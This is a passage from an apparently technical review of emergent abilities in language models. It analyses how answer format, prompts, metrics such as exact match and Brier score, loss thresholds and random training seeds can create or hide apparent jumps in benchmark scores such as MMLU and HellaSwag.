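With the first format, the two small models score close to the guessing rate of 25%, and then the score rises 27 points at the third size. A tester who saw only this curve would probably say that the knowledge emerges at that size, although the knowledge grows by the same amount at every step. The second format removes the jump. The third lowers every score and flattens the curve but doesn't create a jump. A difficult format creates a jump only if it becomes less difficult as models grow.

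The jump can also move. If extra training raised the second model's $f$ from 0.1 to 0.8, its score in the first format would go from 28% to 49%, and the jump would come one model size earlier.

Statisticians call this an interaction between prompt and model size. For two prompts, A and B, it is the difference between two gaps:

$$\big[S(\text{large}, A) - S(\text{small}, A)\big] - \big[S(\text{large}, B) - S(\text{small}, B)\big]$$

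In the example, the gap between the largest and smallest models is 43 points with the first format and 21 with the second, so about half of the apparent effect of size comes from the format. Testing many models with one prompt can't separate the effect of size from that of the format.

There is some support for separating knowing an answer from handling the question format, though real models don't divide so neatly. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) uses "symbol binding" to mean the skill of linking an answer to its letter whatever the order of the options, and compares how well different models do it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also treats choosing an answer and naming its letter as two stages.

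### Letters or full answers

A multiple-choice test can score either the option letters or the full text of the answers, as with the different MMLU programs. In the letter format used here, the prompt lists the options, while in the full-answer format it contains only the question. Switching formats therefore changes both the prompt and the scoring method.

*OLMES* tested both formats on 15 open base models, with five solved examples in each prompt. The table shows percentage scores for ten of these models on ARC-Challenge (the school science questions) and MMLU. Guessing gives about 25%.

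| Model | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, full answers | MMLU, letters | MMLU, full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
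| Llama2-13B | 67.3 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 |

Making Pythia almost seven times larger seems to bring no improvement with letters, but it adds 13 points on ARC-Challenge and nearly 7 on MMLU with full answers. Eight of the 15 models score between 24% and 28% on ARC-Challenge with letters, but between 31% and 50% with full answers.

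This affects how to read the MMLU jump, one of the standard examples of emergence. Wei and colleagues called it striking because it could imply that answering knowledge questions across many subjects takes a model above a certain scale. Testers almost always have models answer MMLU with letters, so the jump could also mean that models below that scale knew some of the answers but couldn't give them as letters. The full-answer scores modestly support this second reading. A score of 31% is not far above guessing, and some of the points above guessing may come from clues in the options, since Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models did surprisingly well with part or all of the question removed.

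Full-answer scoring also understates what strong models can do. The model evaluates each answer without the other options in the prompt, so it can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above". Llama3-70B gets 93.7% of ARC-Challenge right with letters and only 69.0% with full answers. Full-answer scoring therefore smooths the curve both by raising weak models' scores and by lowering strong models' scores, and only the first effect suggests that letter scoring had masked an ability.

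The *OLMES* standard deals with this by running both formats and keeping each model's better score, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows the same rule. This is fair to each model, but a scaling curve built this way uses different formats at its two ends. On ARC-Challenge, Llama2-7B would get its full-answer score of 54.2% and Llama2-13B its letter score of 67.3%. The gap would be 13 points, compared with 2 points if both models got their full-answer scores.

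A model's ability to use letters depends on more than its size. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scores 23 points higher than the much larger Falcon-7B on ARC-Challenge with letters, but 2 points lower with full answers. OLMo-7B-0424, a later version of OLMo-7B with the same number of parameters, scores 40 points higher than the original with letters and 5 points higher with full answers, so most of its gain on this test was skill with letters.

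### One set of questions, three verdicts

Lee and colleagues ran both formats on 22 newer models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. One of their benchmarks is HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday event. These are the scores of the three Llama base models on its 10,042 questions:

| Prompt | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, no solved examples | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
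| Letters, one solved example | 25.5% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
| Full answers, no solved examples | 62.7% | 72.7% | 78.5% |

A tester using the first prompt would conclude that none of the models can do the task, and one using the second would report an ability that emerges between 1 and 3 billion parameters. With the third prompt, scores start high and rise steadily with model size. With this many questions, the standard error is less than half a point, so chance can't explain the differences.

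The first prompt labels the description "Context:", lists four endings with letters, and finishes with "Completion:", but never asks for a letter. A model trained to continue text might well write out the ending itself. With one example, the two larger models can do the task, but the 1-billion-parameter model stays at chance even with ten. Instruction tuning also changes the results. Without examples, the tuned versions of the three models score 25%, 34% and 45%.

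On MMLU, by contrast, the 1-billion-parameter model scores 42% with letters and no examples, well above chance, and only 34% with full answers, so its trouble with HellaSwag isn't a general inability to use letters. The chance of coping, $f$, depends on the task as well as the model. Averaged over all 22 models, letters score 23.5 points higher than full answers on MMLU but 36.4 points lower on HellaSwag, so neither format is easier in general.

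Solved examples can also create part of a jump by harming only the smallest model. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, the three Llama models score 67%, 85% and 92% with letters and no examples. With ten examples they score 38%, 85% and 92%. The rise between the two smaller models grows from 17 points to 47, even though examples are usually added to help. Lee and colleagues averaged these results over five random draws of examples, so one unlucky set does not explain the drop.

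The three models aren't a perfect scaling series, since the two smaller ones are from Llama 3.2 and the largest is from Llama 3.1. But each row compares the same three models, so differences between them can't explain why the pattern across model sizes varies from row to row.

### How models learn to use letters

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this skill with a task that requires no prior knowledge. The prompt states a fact such as "Corn is yellow", asks what color corn is, and offers four colors labelled A to D. Every model in the study answered perfectly when it could reply with the color itself, so any failure with letters comes from the format. The researchers put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, so a model that always picks the same letter scores 25%.

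They then tested copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model saved at different points in its training. Its accuracy went from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some copies that had mastered the letters still did poorly on harder benchmarks. The *OLMES* team saw a similar change in OLMo-7B-0424, whose MMLU score with letters stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens of training while its full-answer score was already improving. In both cases $f$ rises abruptly, as in the worked example, but with training time instead of model size on the horizontal axis.

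If models learn the format from data, then training on similar questions should move the jump. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a curve that stays at the guessing rate until a threshold and then rises with the logarithm of training compute:

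$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the guessing rate, $C$ is training compute and $c$ is the threshold on the log scale. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same compute.

On MMLU, newer models scored about 7 points higher than older ones for the same amount of compute. This advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. It also disappeared without fine-tuning when they scored full answers instead of letters. When they switched ARC and HellaSwag from full answers to letters, the newer models gained an advantage they hadn't had on those benchmarks. For a given amount of compute, newer models seem to know about as much as older ones but to be better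 at answering multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning also lowered the amount of compute at which models began to beat chance. Among the older models, MMLU scores rose above chance at around $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the scale of Pythia-6.9B. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 practice questions, this happened at around $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, the scale of Pythia-410M and about one-seventeenth of the compute. A straight line against log compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after, so most of the jump had become a steady rise.

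This experiment changed the training rather than the prompt, and no prompt could hold 64,000 questions. Training on that many could teach a model some facts as well as the format. Still, the experiment shows that models far below the original threshold were large enough for the task in the form MMLU uses, after some practice on similar questions.

### Harder test formats and smaller models

Letters are one case of a wider problem that developmental psychologists have argued about for decades. A young child may have the ability a test is meant to measure but fail because the test also requires remembering several things at once or explaining an answer aloud. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name.

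Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether auxiliary task demands lower the scores of small models more than those of large ones. They tested 13 open base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and measured each of four abilities with a more demanding method and a less demanding one.

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
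|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning: continuing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Reflective reasoning: resisting an obvious wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the obvious wrong one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word is likely to come next | Read off the word's probability in the passage |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the sentences |

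For three of the abilities, they measured the gap in log odds, where $p$ is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{demand gap} = \log\frac{p_{\text{easy}}}{1-p_{\text{easy}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{hard}}}{1-p_{\text{hard}}}$$

For word prediction, they used the difference between the log probabilities of the right word.

The gap tended to shrink as models grew. The interaction between size and test format was statistically significant for analogical reasoning ($p = 0.009$), word prediction ($p = 0.005$) and grammar ($p = 0.046$), but not for reflective reasoning. Pythia was the exception among the model families, as its gap stayed roughly level in both reasoning tests and in grammar. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because Pythia had much less training text than the others. They also tested ten copies of OLMo 7B saved during training on analogical reasoning and word prediction, and in both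 cases improvement appeared earlier in training on the less demanding test.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about jumps. The first is the choice of scale. Suppose an easier test raises a small model's score from 1% to 10% and a large model's from 50% to 80%. The large model gains more in percentage points (30 against 9), but the small model gains more in log odds (2.4 against 1.4). Published scaling curves usually show percentages, so a demand gap that shrinks in log odds doesn't always make the published curve smoother.

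The other weakness is that a model without the tested ability can still guess some answers correctly when it chooses from a list, but almost none when it has to write the answer. This creates a gap between the two scores for weak models even if the harder test doesn't hide any ability, which makes the result for analogical reasoning less convincing. The problem doesn't arise for word prediction, where both tests use the probability of the same word, or for grammar, where guessing gives 50% on both tests. Word prediction is therefore the strongest of the four results, but a direct reading of the next word's probability measures exactly what developers train a model to do, and few published claims concern anything so close to training.

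The reflective reasoning task shows that an easier test can also give too much credit. In one question, a chair and a coat cost \$13 together, the chair costs \$10 more than the coat, and the task is to find the price of the coat. The obvious answer is \$3, but the right one is \$1.50. The large models strongly preferred the obvious kind of answer. The small models slightly preferred the right answer to the obvious one, but preferred unusual answers to both. Comparing only the right and obvious answers therefore credits the small models for a preference that has little to do with solving the problem.

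### Prompts that ask for worked steps

Chain-of-thought prompts can create a jump in ability by helping large models but not small ones. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. On some tasks, scores stayed flat as models grew when the prompt asked only for an answer, but rose with size when the prompt included worked steps. A tester using the answer-only prompt would have reported no ability at any scale, while one using worked steps would have reported an emergent ability.

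*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the method, reports a similar pattern. The gain was largest for the biggest PaLM model on GSM8K, where the problems take several steps and the curve with ordinary prompting was fairly flat. On this evidence, a flat curve is a poor reason to think larger models will fail at a task, especially one that takes several steps.

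But worked steps, unlike a change of answer format, may let the model do more computation. A network runs a fixed number of layers for each token, and Wei and colleagues point out that a task with $l$ sequential steps might need at least on the order of $l$ layers. A model that writes out its steps can spread them over many tokens. In that case the model can do the task only when it writes out the steps, so the curves with and without written steps are both accurate.

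Extra calculation is only part of the explanation, though. Wei and colleagues also report a method that puts the explanations in the solved examples *after* the answers, so the model gets no extra steps before it replies. This helped only the largest Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters. It probably learned something from the examples that the smaller models could not use.

Training seems to affect this threshold as well. Worked steps in the prompt started to help LaMDA with mathematical word problems at 68 billion parameters. When another team fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out intermediate results for eight-digit addition, the method helped from 40 million parameters up. The tasks are too different for the ratio between these figures to mean much, but 68 billion is not a general minimum size for written steps to be useful.

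### Solved examples that offer a shortcut

A prompt can also make an ability look more general than it is. In an Alignment Forum post, Hobbhahn and Lieberum tested whether GPT-3 could tell cause from effect. They used four sizes of the model and gave it zero, one or five solved examples. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the sizes, but outsiders estimated them at 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Some questions came from BIG-Bench, such as whether "My car got dirty" caused "I washed the car" or the reverse. Others described a chain of collisions.

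In the basic version, three short sentences describe a blue ball hitting a red one, the red one hitting a green one, and the green one dropping into a hole. The model must then name the ball that started the chain.

To rule out knowledge of how balls behave, they also wrote a version with invented words in place of the balls.

Scores rose with model size and with the number of examples. Only the largest model could consistently solve even the simplest problems, so a researcher relying on these prompts might have called causal understanding an emergent ability.

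In the question above, however, the right answer is also the first color in the text, so a model could get it right by copying that color. To test for this, Hobbhahn and Lieberum swapped the first two sentences, so that the story begins with the red ball hitting the green one but the answer is still blue. For the largest model, the swap had a big effect without examples, especially on the balls and invented words, and little effect with one or five examples in the same swapped order. The examples may have helped the model follow the meaning, or they may have shown it which position to copy from.

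The next test separated these explanations by giving the examples in one order and the question in the other. The largest model's accuracy fell by about 0.2 with either one or five examples. In one of these mixed conditions, it did worse with five examples than with one, possibly because the extra examples reinforced the misleading pattern.

A simple calculation suggests how much the shortcut mattered. Suppose that the model copies by position on a share $s$ of the questions and otherwise answers from the meaning, with accuracy $c$. If copying is always right when the orders match and always wrong when they don't, then

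$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{matched}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{mixed}} = \big[s + (1-s)c\big] - (1-s)c = s$$

A fall of 0.2 would mean that the model copied on about a fifth of the questions. The true share could be higher, because copying sometimes works in either order. For instance, the ball that falls into the hole always comes last. Even so, the model seems to have answered most questions in some other way.

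Hobbhahn and Lieberum ran no statistical tests and describe their conclusions as intuitive judgements. They report the size of the fall only for the largest model, so it is hard to tell how the mixed order would change the shape of the curve. The largest model was also a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, so the four models may differ in relevant ways other than size. The most useful part of the experiment is its design, which holds the content fixed and makes the shortcut give a wrong answer.

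### Is coping with a format an ability too?

One could reasonably reply that if small models can't link an answer to a letter and large ones can, an ability really has emerged. Linking symbols to their meanings is a useful skill, and Wiegreffe and colleagues show one model acquiring it quite suddenly. It would count as emergent under the usual definition. Users who need answers in a particular form also have little use for knowledge that a model can't express in that form.

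The reply is right about the skill, but it changes the claim. MMLU is meant to measure knowledge of subjects such as law and history. If a model's score jumps because it has learned to use the answer letters, the jump is weak evidence of when it learned any law. The two explanations also lead to different forecasts. If knowledge jumps at some scale, a developer who wants that knowledge has to build a larger model. If the format is the obstacle, a different prompt or some practice questions may be enough, as they were for models the size of Pythia-410M.

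This skill also probably doesn't depend mainly on size. StableLM2 has it at 1.6 billion parameters, while Falcon lacks it at 7 billion, and two versions of OLMo-7B differ in it by 40 points. Larger models within a family do tend to do better, as Hu and Frank found for other demands, but training seems to matter at least as much. On the inverse scaling tasks, some of the changes in the curve came from prompts that lowered the small models' scores.

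The older MMLU result can fairly be described as showing that larger models, but not smaller ones, could answer knowledge questions *by giving the letter of an option*. That is a real finding, but readers usually drew a broader conclusion from it.

### What a jump across several prompts would show

Suppose that a tester tries several formats and the jump appears at the same size in all of them. For format $k$ and model $m$, the worked example becomes

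$$S_k(m) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,a(m)\,f_k(m)$$

Either the knowledge $a$ jumps, or every $f_k$ jumps at the same size. The second possibility becomes less likely as the formats become more different. Ten paraphrases of a letter prompt would do little to rule it out, because a model that can't use letters will fail them all. A better set would include letters, full answers and free text, with and without solved examples. If the jump appeared in all these formats, that would be good evidence that something other than the format changes at that size. It would not be good evidence that size is the cause, because larger models often differ in their training too. The metric could also be responsible for the jump.

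Another approach is to measure $f$ separately, with a control task like the one about the color of corn, and then work out the knowledge from the score:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{S - \tfrac{1}{4}}{\tfrac{3}{4}f}$$

For the second model in the worked example, a score of 28% and an $f$ of 0.1 give the correct value of 0.4. But the estimate is almost useless when $f$ is small. With 1,000 questions, the score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which leads to an error of 0.19 in $\hat{a}$. Using the format with an $f$ of 0.95 cuts this to 0.02 for the same number of questions. Finding a format that the small models can use is therefore much better than correcting for one that they can't. The control task may also give the wrong $f$, as the contrast between HellaSwag and MMLU in the smallest Llama model suggests.

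The same reasoning applies to failures. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models that process both images and text with children on six cognitive tasks. Its developers tested five small models with four ways of framing each task and two answer formats, 240 combinations in all. On mental rotation, which requires recognising a shape after it has turned, they tried different prompting strategies on models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and on three models that others had fine-tuned for spatial tasks. No strategy reliably beat chance once they had rearranged the answer options to cancel out any preference for a position. This is much better evidence of a missing ability than one failed prompt, especially as the spatial training didn't help. But all the prompts used the same kind of picture, so a model that couldn't make out the shapes would also have failed.

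## Could the jump come from the metric or from chance instead?

A jump that appears with every prompt can still be misleading. An all-or-nothing metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden rise, and rescoring the same answers with a metric that gives partial credit removes some published jumps but not all of them. Chance can have the same effect, because developers usually train only one model of each size. In small experiments, models that differ only in the random choices made during training sometimes split into a group that learns a task and a group that doesn't.

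### How exact match can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the best-known case against the metric. They start from scaling laws, the observation that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose that the average loss of a model with $N$ parameters follows a power law, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$. The chance $p$ of getting a single token right then rises smoothly towards 1:

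$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Exact match gives credit only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the score is roughly

$$\text{exact match}(N) \approx p(N)^L$$

Token edit distance is a gentler metric. It counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one, which comes to about $L(1-p)$. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures:

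| Chance of getting each token right | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, $p^5$ | 0.2% | 7.8% | 59.0% |
| Expected wrong tokens, $5(1-p)$ | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The chance of getting each token right rises by the same amount at each step, and edit distance also improves by equal amounts. But exact match gains less than 8 points in the first step and 51 in the second. A short test also makes the jump look sharper, because a model with a true score of 0.2% has a 78% chance of getting all of 100 questions wrong.

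Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent, which affects the size of the distortion. If a model always got either every token right or every token wrong, exact match would equal $p$ and there would be no distortion. Real models fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since an answer of one letter leaves nothing to multiply. Here the metric works as a threshold: the model gets full credit if the right option has the highest probability, and none otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes such a metric as the probability that a hidden continuous score $Z_s$, for a model of scale $s$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

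$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

On a single question, this turns a gradual change into a step. But a benchmark's average score jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size. Otherwise, it rises gradually. The metric therefore explains jumps on multiple-choice tests less completely than jumps in arithmetic.

### Rescoring GPT-3's answers

To test their argument, Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from the four sizes of GPT-3 then available. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, the jump appeared when the answer had four or five digits. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size.

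They then generated more test questions. Every model now scored above chance, even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. So the small models already had some of the ability, but the original tests had too few questions to detect it. Four models are not many for judging whether a curve is smooth, though. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and these results don't show what happens between those sizes.

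Other companies' models were closed to outsiders, so for BIG-Bench the team worked from published results. They looked for jumps with an emergence score, which compares the overall change in a model family's results with the typical change between neighbouring sizes. For scores $y_i$, ordered by model size, it is

$$\frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

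with a plus sign if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-labelled list, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy.

The 92% figure is suggestive, but hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. In a more direct test, the team rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

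"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also showed that a metric can create a jump where nobody had reported one. In a family of small image-recognition networks, larger networks were steadily better at reading handwritten digits. The same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they got credit only for reading a whole set of digits without a mistake.

The paper's conclusion became more cautious before publication. The May 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The final version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allows that others may really appear abruptly. The evidence supports the later wording much better, because the team could rescore answers from only two model families.

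### Why rescoring can't replace new prompts

Write $y(m, x)$ for the answers that model $m$ gives to prompts $x$, and $M$ for the metric. A published score is then

$$S = M\big(y(m, x)\big)$$

Schaeffer and colleagues keep the answers $y$ fixed and change only $M$. Prompt variation keeps $M$ fixed and changes $x$, which produces new answers. Neither check can replace the other. If a tester rewords an addition problem but keeps exact match as the metric, the score still depends on getting every digit right. Changing the metric can't reveal knowledge that the prompt failed to bring out, as when the small Llama models scored at chance on HellaSwag with letters.

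| Check | What changes | What it can rule out if the jump survives |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same answers with a continuous metric | Only the score | That an all-or-nothing metric created the jump |
| Test more items | The precision of each score | That small models score zero only because the test is short |
| Use different prompts and formats | The model's answers | That one wording or format created the jump |
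| Train again with different random seeds | The model itself | That one lucky or unlucky training run created the jump |

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining several checks of this kind and separating questions by difficulty. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grouped questions by difficulty on six datasets with reported jumps. As model size increased, scores on the easiest questions rose, dipped and then rose steadily, while scores on the hardest fell before they rose. Below the model size at which the jump appeared, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat even though scores in both groups were changing.

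### The reply that some jumps don't depend on exact match

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric in 2022. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. Their examples include MMLU, Word in Context and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which Gopher rose more than 20 points above chance only at 280 billion parameters. This is a good reply to the $p^L$ argument, but not to the argument about thresholds.

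In his 2023 post, Wei adds the task of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, on which the loss bends sharply. He also shows metrics with partial credit that rise steeply at the same model size as exact match. The bend in the loss is the better evidence, because partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth metric. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, two common measures of overlap with a reference text, changed sharply when the error rate per token went from 5% to 10%.

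Wei also argues that exact correctness is often what matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, but it doesn't make the jump unpredictable. In the five-token example, a forecaster who saw per-token chances of 0.3 and 0.6 and expected 0.9 next would predict an exact-match score of 59%, even though no model had yet reached 8%.

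Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could forecast such jumps, but in 2023 saw no substantial evidence that one could. The evidence since then is mixed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes several successes. One method, PassUntil, estimates even tiny chances of solving a problem, which makes it possible to predict larger models' chances from small models. In the DataDecide project, metrics based on probabilities made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. But DataDecide compares training datasets, and predicting which of two datasets will work better is easier than predicting when a score will rise above chance.

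*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study and finds smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The other 28 include tasks with sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks with falling scores, noisy scores or no trend, so jumps are only one reason that performance is hard to forecast.

### Wrong options make multiple choice harder to predict

The three critics returned to multiple choice with a larger team in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The team tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and, for each question, traced the steps that turn probabilities into a score.

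The first step gives the probability of the right answer among everything the model could write. The next step divides this by the total probability of the listed options:

$$\text{share of right option} = \frac{P(\text{right option})}{\sum_i P(\text{option } i)}$$

On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share tracked compute that closely for only about 40%. Converting the share to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

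To predict a multiple-choice score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change as well as that of the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the only wrong option 0.03, while a larger model gives them 0.10 and 0.15. The right option has become five times as probable, but its share of the combined probability is still 40%, so both models choose the wrong option.

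This qualifies the 2023 argument. On multiple-choice questions, switching from accuracy to a continuous metric isn't enough to make scores predictable, because much of their relationship with compute is lost before the metric applies any threshold.

### A threshold in training loss

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, with the same data and architecture. They tested the models on 12 English and Chinese datasets and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size.

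Models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve of score against loss, so a small model trained on more text did about as well as a larger one once their losses matched. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese counterpart of each), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually.

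A threshold in loss can explain a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls towards a floor $L_\infty$ as the number of parameters $N$ grows, with constants $N_0$ and $\beta$. If an ability appears only below a loss of $\eta$, it appears only above a certain size:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\beta} < \eta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\beta}$$

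More training text lowers the loss at every model size, so the threshold moves to a smaller model. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the bend remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this wasn't real progress. On a test with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as better than guessing.

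Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to LaMDA. They infer from the size of the Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each one by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat blind guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth curves would mostly show models learning to spread their guesses evenly across the options. This is a strong objection if the inference is right.

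The loss threshold has weaknesses as evidence. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the two exam benchmarks, so exact-match scoring could still explain the bend on the mathematics problems. The OLMo results suggest that answer format may contribute to the bend on MMLU, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar layout, rose from the start.

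The value of 2.2 also applies only to this training data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so it can't be used to infer the abilities of another company's model from its loss. The general pattern has some support in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), where small models of different sizes learned to recall sequences at almost the same loss, except for the smallest model on one task.

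### Luck in training

Two models can have the same size, data and settings and still turn out differently. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order, and a number called the random seed fixes these choices. Most scaling curves show one training run per size, so a reader can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between runs.

For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds. In one experiment, 200 models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two separate groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. In a counting task with 250 seeds, one seed produced a sudden jump as models grew and another produced an almost straight line.

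A simple calculation shows how this creates jumps. If a share $q$ of training runs succeed, with a score of $s$, and the others fail, with a score of $f$, then

$$\text{average score} = qs + (1-q)f$$

Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 0%, and that success gradually becomes more likely with size.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
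| Average score over many runs | 18% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model per size will see only scores of 0% and 90%, so any improvement looks like a jump. The size at which the first high score appears depends partly on chance. It is size 2 in 32% of cases and size 3 in 29%. Yet the average score rises by 18 points at every step. In the addition experiment, too, the most common score jumped while the average score and the share of successful runs changed more gradually.

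There was also a real threshold. No model could handle the longer numbers until it had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer (the parts of the network that draw information from earlier tokens). As soon as models reached that size, a group of runs succeeded, but most still failed, so training only one model per size would usually put the threshold too high.

The metric doesn't explain the two groups. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the models still fell into two groups. In these experiments, each model either learns the general method or fails to.

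Training large models from scratch many times was too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers started from a Qwen model with 500 million parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they didn't give a valid option. With 10%, some copies scored near zero while others scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored at least 25%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, no group of copies scored near zero at the 10% mixture.

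So the groups differed mostly in whether a copy had relearned the answer format, which is weak evidence about the role of luck in learning law or history. Resetting two parts of a trained model also introduces much less randomness than training a new one from scratch. But the result does show that chance can decide whether a model can handle a format, which is one possible cause of a jump on MMLU.

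The experiment also complicates the idea of a loss threshold. The 80 copies' overall training losses formed one smooth group, but their losses on MMLU formed several. Models with similar training loss can therefore differ in what they can do, at least near the point where an ability appears. Du and colleagues trained each combination of size and data only once, so their results wouldn't reveal such differences.

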